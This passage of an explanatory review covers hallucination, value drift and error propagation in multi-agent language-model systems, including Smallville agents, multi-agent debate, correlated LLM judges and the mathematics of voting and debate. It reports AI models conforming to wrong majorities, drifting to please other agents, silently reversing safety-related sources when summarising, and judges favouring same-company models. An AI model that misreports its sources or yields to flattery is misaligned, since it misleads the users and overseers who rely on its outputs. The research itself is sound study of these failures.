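# Hallucination and value alignment in multi-agent LLM systems for social simulation and question answering

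## How groups of language models simulate societies and answer questions

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold conversations. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly run these models in groups, for two main purposes. In social simulation, each model plays a person, such as a voter or a resident of a town, and researchers study what the population does. In question answering, one model looks up documents, another drafts an answer, and others check or dispute it. In both cases, the text one model writes becomes part of another model's input.

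Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and they do not always express the values their operators intended. In this design, the next model may repeat, embellish or correct such a mistake. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a critical review of 74 studies of social simulation, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue that the limitations of single models can spread through a simulated population, grow out of proportion, or shrink as the agents converge on an average character.

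### Agents, personas, memories and topologies

An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions, and often with its own memory and tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, calls tools and keeps track of state. Two agents can therefore share one model and differ only in their instructions and stored text. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs are used as inputs to one another or combined into one result.

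A persona is a description of the person an agent plays, including their background, opinions and values. A memory is stored text from earlier events, parts of which the harness puts back into the model's input when they seem relevant. The model itself does not change during such a simulation, so whatever an agent "learns" from its neighbours is stored in its memory or in the current conversation.

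Topology is the pattern of who reads whose output. In a chain, each agent reads only its predecessor's output, so a detail that one agent drops is lost to every agent after it. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and its mistakes can reach the whole group in one step. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's output. Simulated towns usually have no fixed topology, because who talks to whom depends on who meets. They range from 25 agents in the first well-known example to more than 10,000 on some platforms, according to Taillandier and colleagues.

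### One simulated conversation

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populates a small video-game town called Smallville with 25 agents, all running on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One agent plays John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper. In his one-paragraph persona, John loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores them as John's first memories.

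Late one afternoon John comes home and the game reports that Eddy is taking a short walk. The software stores this observation and then searches John's memories for context. Each memory receives a score,

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with every term rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval, a loss of about 11% over a day. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model itself gave when the memory was formed. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. The best-scoring memories show that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while thinking about it.

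The model now receives John's description, the time, the observation and a summary of these memories, and the software asks it whether John should react. It writes a message: "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" The software treats this message as a new event for Eddy, runs the same search through his memories and adds the dialogue so far. The model then writes Eddy's reply, which says that the work is going well and the walks help. The loop continues until one agent ends the conversation. Both agents store what they perceived. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software also asks the model to draw general conclusions from the latest 100 records, and it stores these "reflections" in memory with the observations.

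Agents can pass on what they remember from conversations to others who were not there. In another scene, Eddy tells John that he is enjoying the composition, and John tells Mei after Eddy has left. Park and colleagues measured this spread with two pieces of news, each known to only one agent at the start. After two game days, 8 of the 25 agents could report that a neighbour was running for mayor, and 13 could report that a café owner, Isabella, was planning a Valentine's Day party. The researchers traced every such answer to a conversation in the agent's memory. The news was true within the game, but agents made up some details around it. Isabella's agent added that the candidate would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had discussed. Another agent said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, apparently based on the model's general knowledge of the economist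 with the same name.

An agent's values could also shift during the simulation. Other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event for the party, and Isabella's agent rarely refused such suggestions. It later claimed a strong interest in English literature, which had no basis in its persona. Park and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made the agents too cooperative.

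In this work's main test, 100 human evaluators ranked the agents' interview answers by believability. The full design ranked above versions with parts of the memory system switched off, and above crowdworkers playing the same characters. Believability is a weaker standard than resemblance to a real population, and the study did not compare the agents with a real town.

### One question, several agents

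A question-answering group can be equally simple. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented news item that is also a useful example here. TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and the chief executive blames supply problems. Suppose a user asks how the quarter went.

1. A retrieving agent searches a collection of documents and returns the article.
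2. A drafting agent reads the question and the article, and writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion.
3. A checking agent splits the draft into single claims and compares each with the article. The revenue figure passes and "exceeded" fails.
4. A combining agent merges the checked draft with any others and writes the final answer.

Each step can also fail. The search may return an outdated article. The checker may receive only the draft, so it can test little beyond whether the draft sounds right. The combiner may take a majority vote among drafts that all contain the same mistake.

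*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a multi-agent debate procedure in which several copies of one model answer a question independently, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more further rounds. In one example, the agents must find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answers 225, and the second gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changes its answer to 560, and then to 595 in the next round.

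With three agents debating over two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67% for a single agent to 82%, and on grade-school mathematics from 77% to 85%. A majority vote without debate reached only 69% and 81%, so exchanging reasoning improved accuracy more than repeated sampling did. The evidence is weaker for factual questions. Accuracy on biographies of computer scientists rose from 66% to 74%, but the published comparison has no majority vote for the factual tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from discussion. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", which may lead them to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn produced longer debates and better answers.

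### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the evidence or input does not support. The TechCorp draft contradicts its source article, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If the draft had also said that TechCorp will close a factory, which the article neither confirms nor refutes, that claim would usually be called an extrinsic hallucination, even if it turned out to be true. A checker can catch the contradiction using only the article, but it needs another source to determine whether a factory is closing.

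Whether a claim is true also depends on what it is checked against. If a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and a model answers that he is fictional and has no address, the answer contradicts the prompt but is right about the world. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, a view that selects the part of that world relevant to the input, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The unverifiable factory closure is unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination. Researchers who study summaries would generally count it, so two studies can report different hallucination rates for the same texts.

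*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead judges hallucination by comparing a model's output with its input and training data, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter, "factuality". If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction is sensible for developers, who need different fixes for the two problems. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it.

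The difference between these definitions matters in a multi-agent system because the second agent's input is the first agent's output. If the first agent writes a falsehood and the second repeats it exactly, the second has been faithful to its input, but the final answer is still wrong. A low rate of contradiction at each step therefore does not guarantee a true result.

### When a simulation needs false beliefs

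A false statement is a defect in question answering, but a simulation of how rumours spread needs agents that repeat rumours. Under the definition above, the reference world for such an agent includes what its character believes, so an agent that plays a conspiracy theorist but recites only verified facts portrays the character badly. The Adam Smith error in Smallville was still a defect, because nothing in the persona or the events called for it.

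In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat model errors as a resource. Their framework, CogMir, recreates classic experiments on human bias with agents as the subjects. One experiment tests herding, or following earlier agents' choices instead of one's own judgment of the evidence. Seven scripted participants answer a two-choice question, and the agent answers last. This setup is based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for which CogMir uses a human benchmark of 36% conformity.

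Liu and colleagues conclude that agents and people conform to a similarly high degree, but their results vary widely by model and type of question. On questions to which all seven models knew the answer, the closest match to Asch's easy task, the models followed a unanimous wrong majority between 0% and 7% of the time. On unanswerable questions, such as the weather on a day in 2027, where the majority's answer could not be shown to be wrong, the rate ranged from 0% for two models to 99.9% for GPT-4. A single dissenter makes it easier for people to resist the majority, but made several models conform more. In a test of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, GPT-3.5 showed the error 93% of the time and the other six models never did.

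The "humans" in these tests were simulated, and the models are now old. CogMir does establish that a simulation can legitimately require a model to make an error. Researchers still need to test separately each time whether the model makes the same error people make under the same conditions.

### Two meanings of value alignment

"Alignment" also has two meanings. Designer alignment is how well an agent's conduct matches the values its developers or operators intend. Persona fidelity is how well the values an agent expresses match those of the person it is supposed to simulate. Both ideas go by several names in the literature. *An Explainable Emotion Alignment Framework for LLM-Empowered Agent in Metaverse Service Ecosystem* (2025) separates the alignment of models with human expectations and ethics from the alignment of agents with human behaviour. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social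 Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) uses "behavioral alignment" for the match between the decisions of simulated and human participants.

The developer's values and the persona's values often agree, but they conflict when an agent has to play a person whose views the developer trained it to avoid. Suppose a survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and the persona is a man who strongly agrees. An agent that answers "disagree" reflects its developer's values and misreports the man's. If many agents do the same, the simulated country looks more egalitarian than the real one.

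*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the survey questions tested, models produced claims that agreed with the question whatever the simulated person's demographic profile. It attributes part of the difficulty to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people approve of. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how faithfully models role-play 800 fictional characters, divided equally into four groups. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is a concern for simulations of markets or elections because they need to represent ordinary selfishness. However, language models did the scoring, and results for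 fictional characters may not apply to survey respondents.

The same conflict can arise in a question-answering pipeline, at any step where one agent summarises a source for the next. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models take to be true. When asked to summarise both versions, every aligned model was less often faithful to the one that contradicted this view, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On safety topics, 6.2% of summaries by Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the source before preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers). The training raised this share to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from hallucination because the model suppresses content rather than inventing it. Under the definition of Liu,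 Gangal and colleagues, a reversed summary is a hallucination if the source is the sole authority. In either case, the next agent receives no sign that the summary differs from the source.

### Measuring values

To say whether an agent's values match a persona's, or have moved, researchers need a scale. Two instruments from the social sciences recur.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people across cultures recognise ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values such as conformity and tradition near each other and competing values on opposite sides, so a person who ranks power highly tends to rank universalism low. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a common measure of these values, describes a person in a sentence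 or two and asks respondents how much that person is like them. Analysts usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, because the theory concerns priorities among values. Researchers can give the same items to an agent playing a character and compute the same scores.

The World Values Survey supplies the data on real populations. Since 1981 it has collected answers from national samples, in repeated waves, about work, religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised many of these answers on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. A stricter test of a simulated population than matching the survey's averages is whether its answers to different questions correlate as real people's do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM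 Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which neither personas nor extra training reproduced those correlations.

Value drift is a change in the values an agent expresses, over time or through interaction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures it as the difference between a persona's position in its first two conversations and its position over the whole history. Such a measure misses the many personas that are wrong from the start.

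### The LLM judge

Having people score conversations and long answers is slow and expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. Its main weakness is that it may make the same errors it is supposed to find.

A CogMir test shows how far LLM judges and human readers can differ. Liu and colleagues passed short stories along a chain of 15 agents, each of which paraphrased the previous version. When the agents were GPT-4, two LLM judges, one of them also GPT-4, marked 0.07% of the retellings as changed in meaning, while human readers marked 9.5%. Shared errors may have caused the gap, though the test does not prove it. Larger studies show that such errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they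 chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. A judge that compares answers with its own will mark a shared mistake as correct, and the judges in this study inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Adding judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families on a panel and measured the average correlation between their errors, φ. The number of independent votes to which *k* judges amount is

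n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best single member on 71.8%, while independent judges of the same individual quality would have reached about 94%. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which people disagree, and "right" meant matching the majority view of 100 human annotators. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to other tasks, but the correlation has persisted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model, and also in vendors' higher-tier products. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that agreement between a judge and the model under test is not automatically independent verification.

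### Propagation, amplification and attenuation

A claim or a value shift propagates when it passes from one agent to another, whether or not it grows. For example, three agents in a chain, A, B and C, report TechCorp's revenue. The true figure is $2.1 billion, but A writes $2.2 billion, an error of $0.1 billion. If B and C copy A's number, the error propagates at constant size. If B writes "well over $2.2 billion" and C turns this into $2.4 billion, the error grows to $0.3 billion, which is called amplification. If B copies A's number but C consults the article and reports the midpoint, $2.15 billion, the error shrinks to $0.05 billion, which is called attenuation.

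The amplification factor is the final error divided by the initial error. It is 1 when B and C copy, 3 when C writes $2.4 billion, and 0.5 when C splits the difference. Some researchers divide instead by the error of a single agent working alone, so a factor above 1 means that the group did worse than one agent would have. The result depends just as much on how a study measures error. When B and C copy the mistake, the error triples if measured by the number of agents stating it but stays the same if measured by distance from the truth.

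The corresponding quantity for values is susceptibility, which is how far an agent's expressed value moves when the values its peers express move by one unit. Suppose all three agents rate the importance of tradition on a six-point scale, and B and C each have a susceptibility of 0.4 to the agent before them. If an operator raises A's rating by one point, B's rises by 0.4 and C's by 0.16. The effect shrinks with each agent, but the group's average still rises by about half a point.

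## Mathematical models of how errors and opinions spread

The amplification factor and susceptibility describe what happened in one group of agents. Researchers need a mathematical model to predict the effect of a longer chain, a larger committee or another round of debate. The five models in this section are easy to calculate with because they reduce each agent to a few numbers. Several of their conclusions depend on agents making mistakes independently, but agents that run on the same or similar language models usually make correlated mistakes.

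### Error along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, use a formula that computes each agent's error from its predecessor's:

h_i = αh_(i−1) + c

Here h_i is the hallucination score of the i-th agent's answer, averaged over the claims in that answer and ranging from 0 to 1. The coefficient α is the share of the previous agent's error that carries over, and c is the error added at every step, for example because the question is ambiguous. The full version also has a random term.

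Suppose that α = 0.8, c = 0.05 and the first agent scores 0.42. The second agent then scores 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.386, and the third scores 0.359. The scores fall towards c/(1 − α) = 0.25, and each agent closes a fifth of the remaining distance. They level off above zero because every agent adds some error while removing some. With α = 1, the error score would rise by 0.05 with each agent until the formula broke down, since the score cannot exceed 1.

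The amplification factor in this model depends on the first agent as well as the later ones. In the example, the factor after three agents is 0.359/0.42 = 0.85. If the first agent instead had an error of 0.10, the same two successors would raise it to 0.13 and then 0.154, a factor of 1.54. Even with identical later agents, a study will therefore tend to find attenuation if it starts from poor drafts and amplification if it starts from good ones.

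Jamshidi and colleagues found that the error in their three-agent chains fell on average from 0.422 to 0.272. These two values alone are not enough to predict how a longer chain would behave, because two different sets of parameters fit them equally well. With α = 0.80 and c = 0, the error would eventually disappear, while with α = 0.5 and c = 0.11 it would settle at about 0.22.

Each score in the formula also depends only on the one before it, but the agents in these experiments read the original question and all earlier answers, so a mistake that the second agent removed could return in the third agent's answer. The value of α probably differs between agents, and between obvious slips and common misconceptions.

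*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) applies the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, to handovers between agents. A summary cannot contain more information about a result than the material it summarises. If α is below 1, later agents must therefore be correcting what they inherit with something besides their predecessor's text, such as the original question, a document or what they learned in training.

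### Independent subtasks and a checker

When agents work side by side on different parts of a job, a single mistake can spoil the result. If n subtasks each fail with probability p, and they fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.05 and n = 10, the failure rate is 0.40. Banu then adds a central checker that sees all the results and catches each error with probability d. Only uncaught errors count, so p(1 − d) replaces p in the formula. A checker that catches 75% of errors reduces the failure rate from 0.40 to about 0.12.

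Dividing these rates by p gives amplification factors of 8.0 without the checker and 2.4 with it. The factors can never exceed n without the checker and n(1 − d) with it, which here are 10 and 2.5. Both factors compare the system with one agent doing one subtask. A single agent that worked through all ten subtasks at the same error rate would also fail 40% of the time, so the factor of 8 reflects the number of subtasks and does not show that dividing them among agents did any harm.

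For the same reason, factors from experiments are hard to compare with the formula. Banu cites benchmarks with an average factor of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The theory also predicts a higher factor for independent agents. But most of those teams had three agents, for which the formula gives a factor of at most 3. Banu warns against treating the measured values as estimates of n or d.

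Shared mistakes make this kind of job less likely to fail. If all ten agents fail on the same occasions, the job fails only 5% of the time. Assuming independent errors is therefore pessimistic about the workers, but it is optimistic about the checker, because a checker with the same blind spots as the workers catches fewer of their errors. With d = 0.4, the failure rate is 0.26. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the checker changes a result that was right.

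### Majority voting

When all agents answer the same question and vote, the classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, and that they are independent, equally reliable and more often right than wrong. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

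If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. With 101 agents, this rises to about 0.98. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, a majority of five is right with probability 0.317, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single agent.

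When agents vote among more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough group of independent agents will almost always choose the right answer if each agent is more likely to pick it than any single wrong answer, even if each is right less than half the time. For example, if each agent picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, five agents choose correctly about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. This advantage disappears when the wrong answers cluster on one misconception, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer.

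Independence is the condition that language models violate most clearly. Five agents that always give the same answer are right together exactly as often as one of them, which is 60% of the time in the example. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) derives the accuracy of a three-agent majority when votes are partly correlated. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time when the agents are independent, but only 60.8% when the correlation between their votes is 0.5. The study also examined three sets of trading signals from language models and found a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that independent signals would have achieved. Kohli also found shortfalls, of 8 to 22 percentage points, in panels of LLM judges.

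Adding voters does little to solve this problem. Under Kohli's formula, a panel whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to at most 1/φ independent votes, however many judges it has. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), where the correlation is 0.1, the vote share of a thousand agents varies about as much as that of ten independent agents.

However, a group's accuracy depends on why its votes are correlated as well as on the number of effective votes. Suppose that a fifth of questions are misleading, and that agents are right 20% of the time on those and 70% of the time on ordinary questions. Their average accuracy is 60%. A very large group will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy will be close to 80%. The correlation between votes is about 0.17, which corresponds to at most six effective votes. The approximation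 in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats the group as that many independent voters, would put its accuracy at only 69%.

If the misleading questions were only difficult, and agents were still right 55% of the time, a large enough group would get those right too. *Odds Law* proves more generally that a shared influence that only adds noise slows the group's improvement, while one that pushes agents below chance on some questions sets a permanent limit on it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a related model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted the cost of errors on questions outside the fitting data, so at least some of these shared errors are predictable.

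### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues ask whether debate makes agents more likely to be right. They represent an agent's belief as a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which define a probability distribution called a Dirichlet distribution. The process works like drawing coloured balls from an urn. Suppose that three identical agents answer a question with two options:

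1. Each agent's urn starts with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6.
2. Each agent answers at random according to its belief. (Formally, it first draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those, but the overall chance of a right answer is still 0.6.)
3. Each agent reads all three answers, including its own, and adds one ball to its urn for each answer.
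4. The agents answer again from their new urns.

The new belief depends on how many of the three answers were right:

| Right answers | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |

Belief rises more often than it falls, but the falls are larger on average. Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6, the same as the current belief. This makes belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Debate can therefore move a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero.

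The theorem's symmetry condition requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Under this condition, if an agent with belief p has A balls in its urn and reads m answers, an average of mp answers will be right. Its expected new belief is therefore (Ap + mp)/(A + m), which equals p and proves the theorem.

Identical agents that all read one another always meet this condition, because they add the same balls and stay identical, and so do agents that read nobody else. A line of three agents does not meet it in an example from Choi and colleagues, where all three start with a belief of 0.5 and only the first answers correctly. Since the agents at the ends read only the middle agent and themselves, the beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, whose average belief is now 0.383, so its own expected belief drifts from 0.4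 to 0.394. Beliefs drift towards the neighbours' average, which can be closer to the truth or further from it. If agents start with different beliefs but have equally full urns and all read one another, individual beliefs can drift while the group's average stays constant in expectation.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual agents, and the accuracy of a vote can change differently. In the three-agent example, the probability that a vote is right falls from 0.648 before the debate to 0.642 after one round, because the agents have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. Under these assumptions, voting immediately is slightly better than debating first.

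### What makes debate better or worse than neutral

The urn model leaves out most of what agents write. Every answer adds one ball, however good or bad the argument for it is. If agents can recognise good arguments, right answers will have more influence and belief in them will tend to rise.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that when agents give more weight to more confident answers, belief in the right answer rises on average, provided that confident answers are more often right. In the three-agent example, if each right answer adds 1.2 balls and each wrong one adds 0.8, the expected belief after one round is 0.631 instead of 0.6. If the wrong answers are the confident ones, the weights are reversed and the expected belief falls to 0.568. Starting with a more diverse set of answers makes it more likely that the right one is present, but does not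 change the neutral updates that follow.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a "private critique" to the model to represent an agent's own assessment of the debate. The critique also raises the expected belief if it favours the right answer.

An earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) assumes that a hidden concept determines the agents' answers, and that at least one initial answer fits the true concept better than any false one. Under these assumptions, reading that answer makes the other agents more accurate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result is compatible with neutrality, despite the apparent contradiction, because debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and helps when one of them has a recognisably better answer.

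Yoa and colleagues use this idea to design a group in which a leader answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only when it is unsure. This breaks the symmetry condition, but their proof that the design improves accuracy needs three more assumptions. At least one consulted agent must have the right answer with some minimum probability, reading that answer must make the leader more accurate by some minimum amount, and consultation must otherwise do no harm. If the leader is unsure about 30% of questions, the right answer is available for half of those, and reading it adds 20 percentage points, the guaranteed gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. The assumption of no harm is the most doubtful, since Du and colleagues found that debating agents are rather agreeable.

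Real debates are only partly neutral. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. With one LLM, accuracy stayed at 0.80 on medical questions but fell steadily from 0.49 to 0.40 on formal logic. The urn model does not predict this decline. Zhu and colleagues point out that the urn model also omits position bias (the effect of message order on an agent's response) and any improvement an agent makes by reflecting on its own answer.

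### Averaging opinions

Many opinions and values lie on a scale, and researchers usually model these with averages. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it reads:

b_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij b_j(t)

Here b_j(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and W_ij is the weight that agent i gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose agents A, B and C rate the importance of tradition at 2, 4 and 6. If each agent weights all three opinions equally, they all rate it at 4 after one round.

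Now suppose that B and C each give A a weight of 0.8 and themselves 0.2, while A gives itself 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. The group still reaches agreement, but at 2.6, because A's initial opinion determines 80% of the result.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended this model in 1990 so that agents keep some weight on their starting view:

b_i(t+1) = (1 − λ_i)b_i(0) + λ_i Σ_j W_ij b_j(t)

The parameter λ_i measures how open the agent is to influence, much like susceptibility. With λ = 0.5 and equal weights, the ratings 2, 4 and 6 move to 3, 4 and 5 and stay there, so half of the disagreement remains. This model seems to describe an agent with a persona better, because the software can include the same persona description in the agent's input at every turn.

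Neither model lets an opinion leave the range of the starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that, for some families of language models, agents' belief in the correct answer did move outside that range. The paper attributes this to a hidden "anchor" that differs from the agents' first stated opinion. If the same happens with values, a simulated group could settle on a position that none of its personas held at the start.

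How well the averaging models fit also depends on which language model the agents use. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents using DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 followed the averaging models closely, but Mistral Large agents did not. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which agents failed to reach the agreement that DeGroot's model predicts.

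### When agents attend to only a few others

DeGroot's model also shows when a group's average estimate is better than an individual's. Suppose each agent starts with an independent, equally noisy estimate of some quantity, and agent i's estimate ends up with weight q_i in the group's result. The effective number of independent opinions is then 1/Σq_i², which equals the number of agents if all the weights are the same. In the example where A dominates, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the three agents count as only about 1.5 independent opinions.

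Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that these weights depend on more than who can read whom, because an agent takes in only part of what it receives. In their model, a source's score for a given reader is the reader's exposure to the source multiplied by the source's prominence in the network. The source's influence on that reader is proportional to this score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the width of attention. For example, if three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights equal their scores when β = 1. With narrower attention (β = 0.3), the weights are about 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04. With wider attention (β = 3), they are more even, at about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.29.

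Liu and colleagues then prove that narrow attention limits the effective number of independent opinions in a group, whatever the group's size. They assume that every other agent gives its highest attention score to the same agent, which in turn attends mainly to one other. If attention is narrow enough, the effective number is at most 8, and it approaches a limit of at most 2 as attention narrows further. How narrow attention must be depends on how far the top source's score exceeds the others and on how many sources each agent reads.

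Wide attention removes this limit, but it gives every agent equal weight only if connections run both ways and all agents have the same number of them. In a star with one agent at the centre and 99 around it, the effective number of opinions is only about 4, because the central agent receives half the total weight. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a correction that reduces the weight of any source receiving more than its share of attention. If every agent receives the same total attention, the group recovers the full benefit of its size.

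The researchers tested the theory on groups of Qwen2.5 agents. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue, and a confident agent with a wrong answer occupied the most influential position. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In the game Werewolf, where players try to identify a hidden opponent, the gain was 61 points. Accuracy did not collapse under narrow attention when the researchers removed the misleading agent. With narrow attention and the correction applied once per round, accuracy rose over the discussion from 0.10 to 0.61 in the first task, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 in Werewolf.

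These experiments are good evidence that restricting what agents read can make a group follow one bad source, but weaker evidence that language models restrict their own attention, because the software chose which messages each agent saw. The theorem that links the mathematical model to real agents also does not apply to these two tasks, because it requires agents to keep some weight on their initial views and these agents did not. In a separate test with numerical estimates, where the theorem did apply, the model explained about 74% of the variation in the groups' results.

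Liu and colleagues also assume that agents start with independent errors and that agents' beliefs do not affect whom they read. Copies of one language model are likely to share errors, which no choice of attention weights can correct. If the initial errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the group's average never falls below a tenth of a single agent's variance, even when every opinion counts equally. Agents on a social platform may also violate the second assumption by following others who agree with them.

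## Experiments on question answering by chains, teams and debates

Only experiments can measure some of the quantities in the previous section's models, such as the share of an error that one agent passes to the next. Four large studies have compared groups of agents with single agents on questions and tasks with checkable answers. Simple voting usually improved accuracy. Discussion and teamwork helped on some tasks but made results much worse on others.

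### A chain of three language models

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, for a total of 1,250 answers. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

Each answer received its hallucination score in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, for example separating where photosynthesis happens from what it produces.
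2. Software compares each claim with a list of verified facts about the topic. The claim's score rises if no fact on the list is close to it in meaning, or if it resembles a known pattern of hallucination, such as an invented name.
3. An LLM judge estimates how likely the claim is to be correct, unsupported, fabricated, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. These probabilities give a second score.
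4. The software averages the two scores, giving more weight to the fact list when the claims match it closely, and then averages over all claims in the answer.

The result differs from the percentage of false claims because a true statement that resembles nothing on the list scores badly in the second step, and even a fully supported claim scores above zero. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore report factual accuracy, the agreement between claims and reference facts, as a separate measure.

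In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of 0.64. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores fell less in the two-agent chains, hallucination from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

To see how both could fall together, the researchers matched claims in each answer with the closest claims in the next one. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and left 21.3% unchanged, while 7.3% became worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. Deletion and overcorrection together made up 15.2%. The remaining 1.6% changed in meaning.

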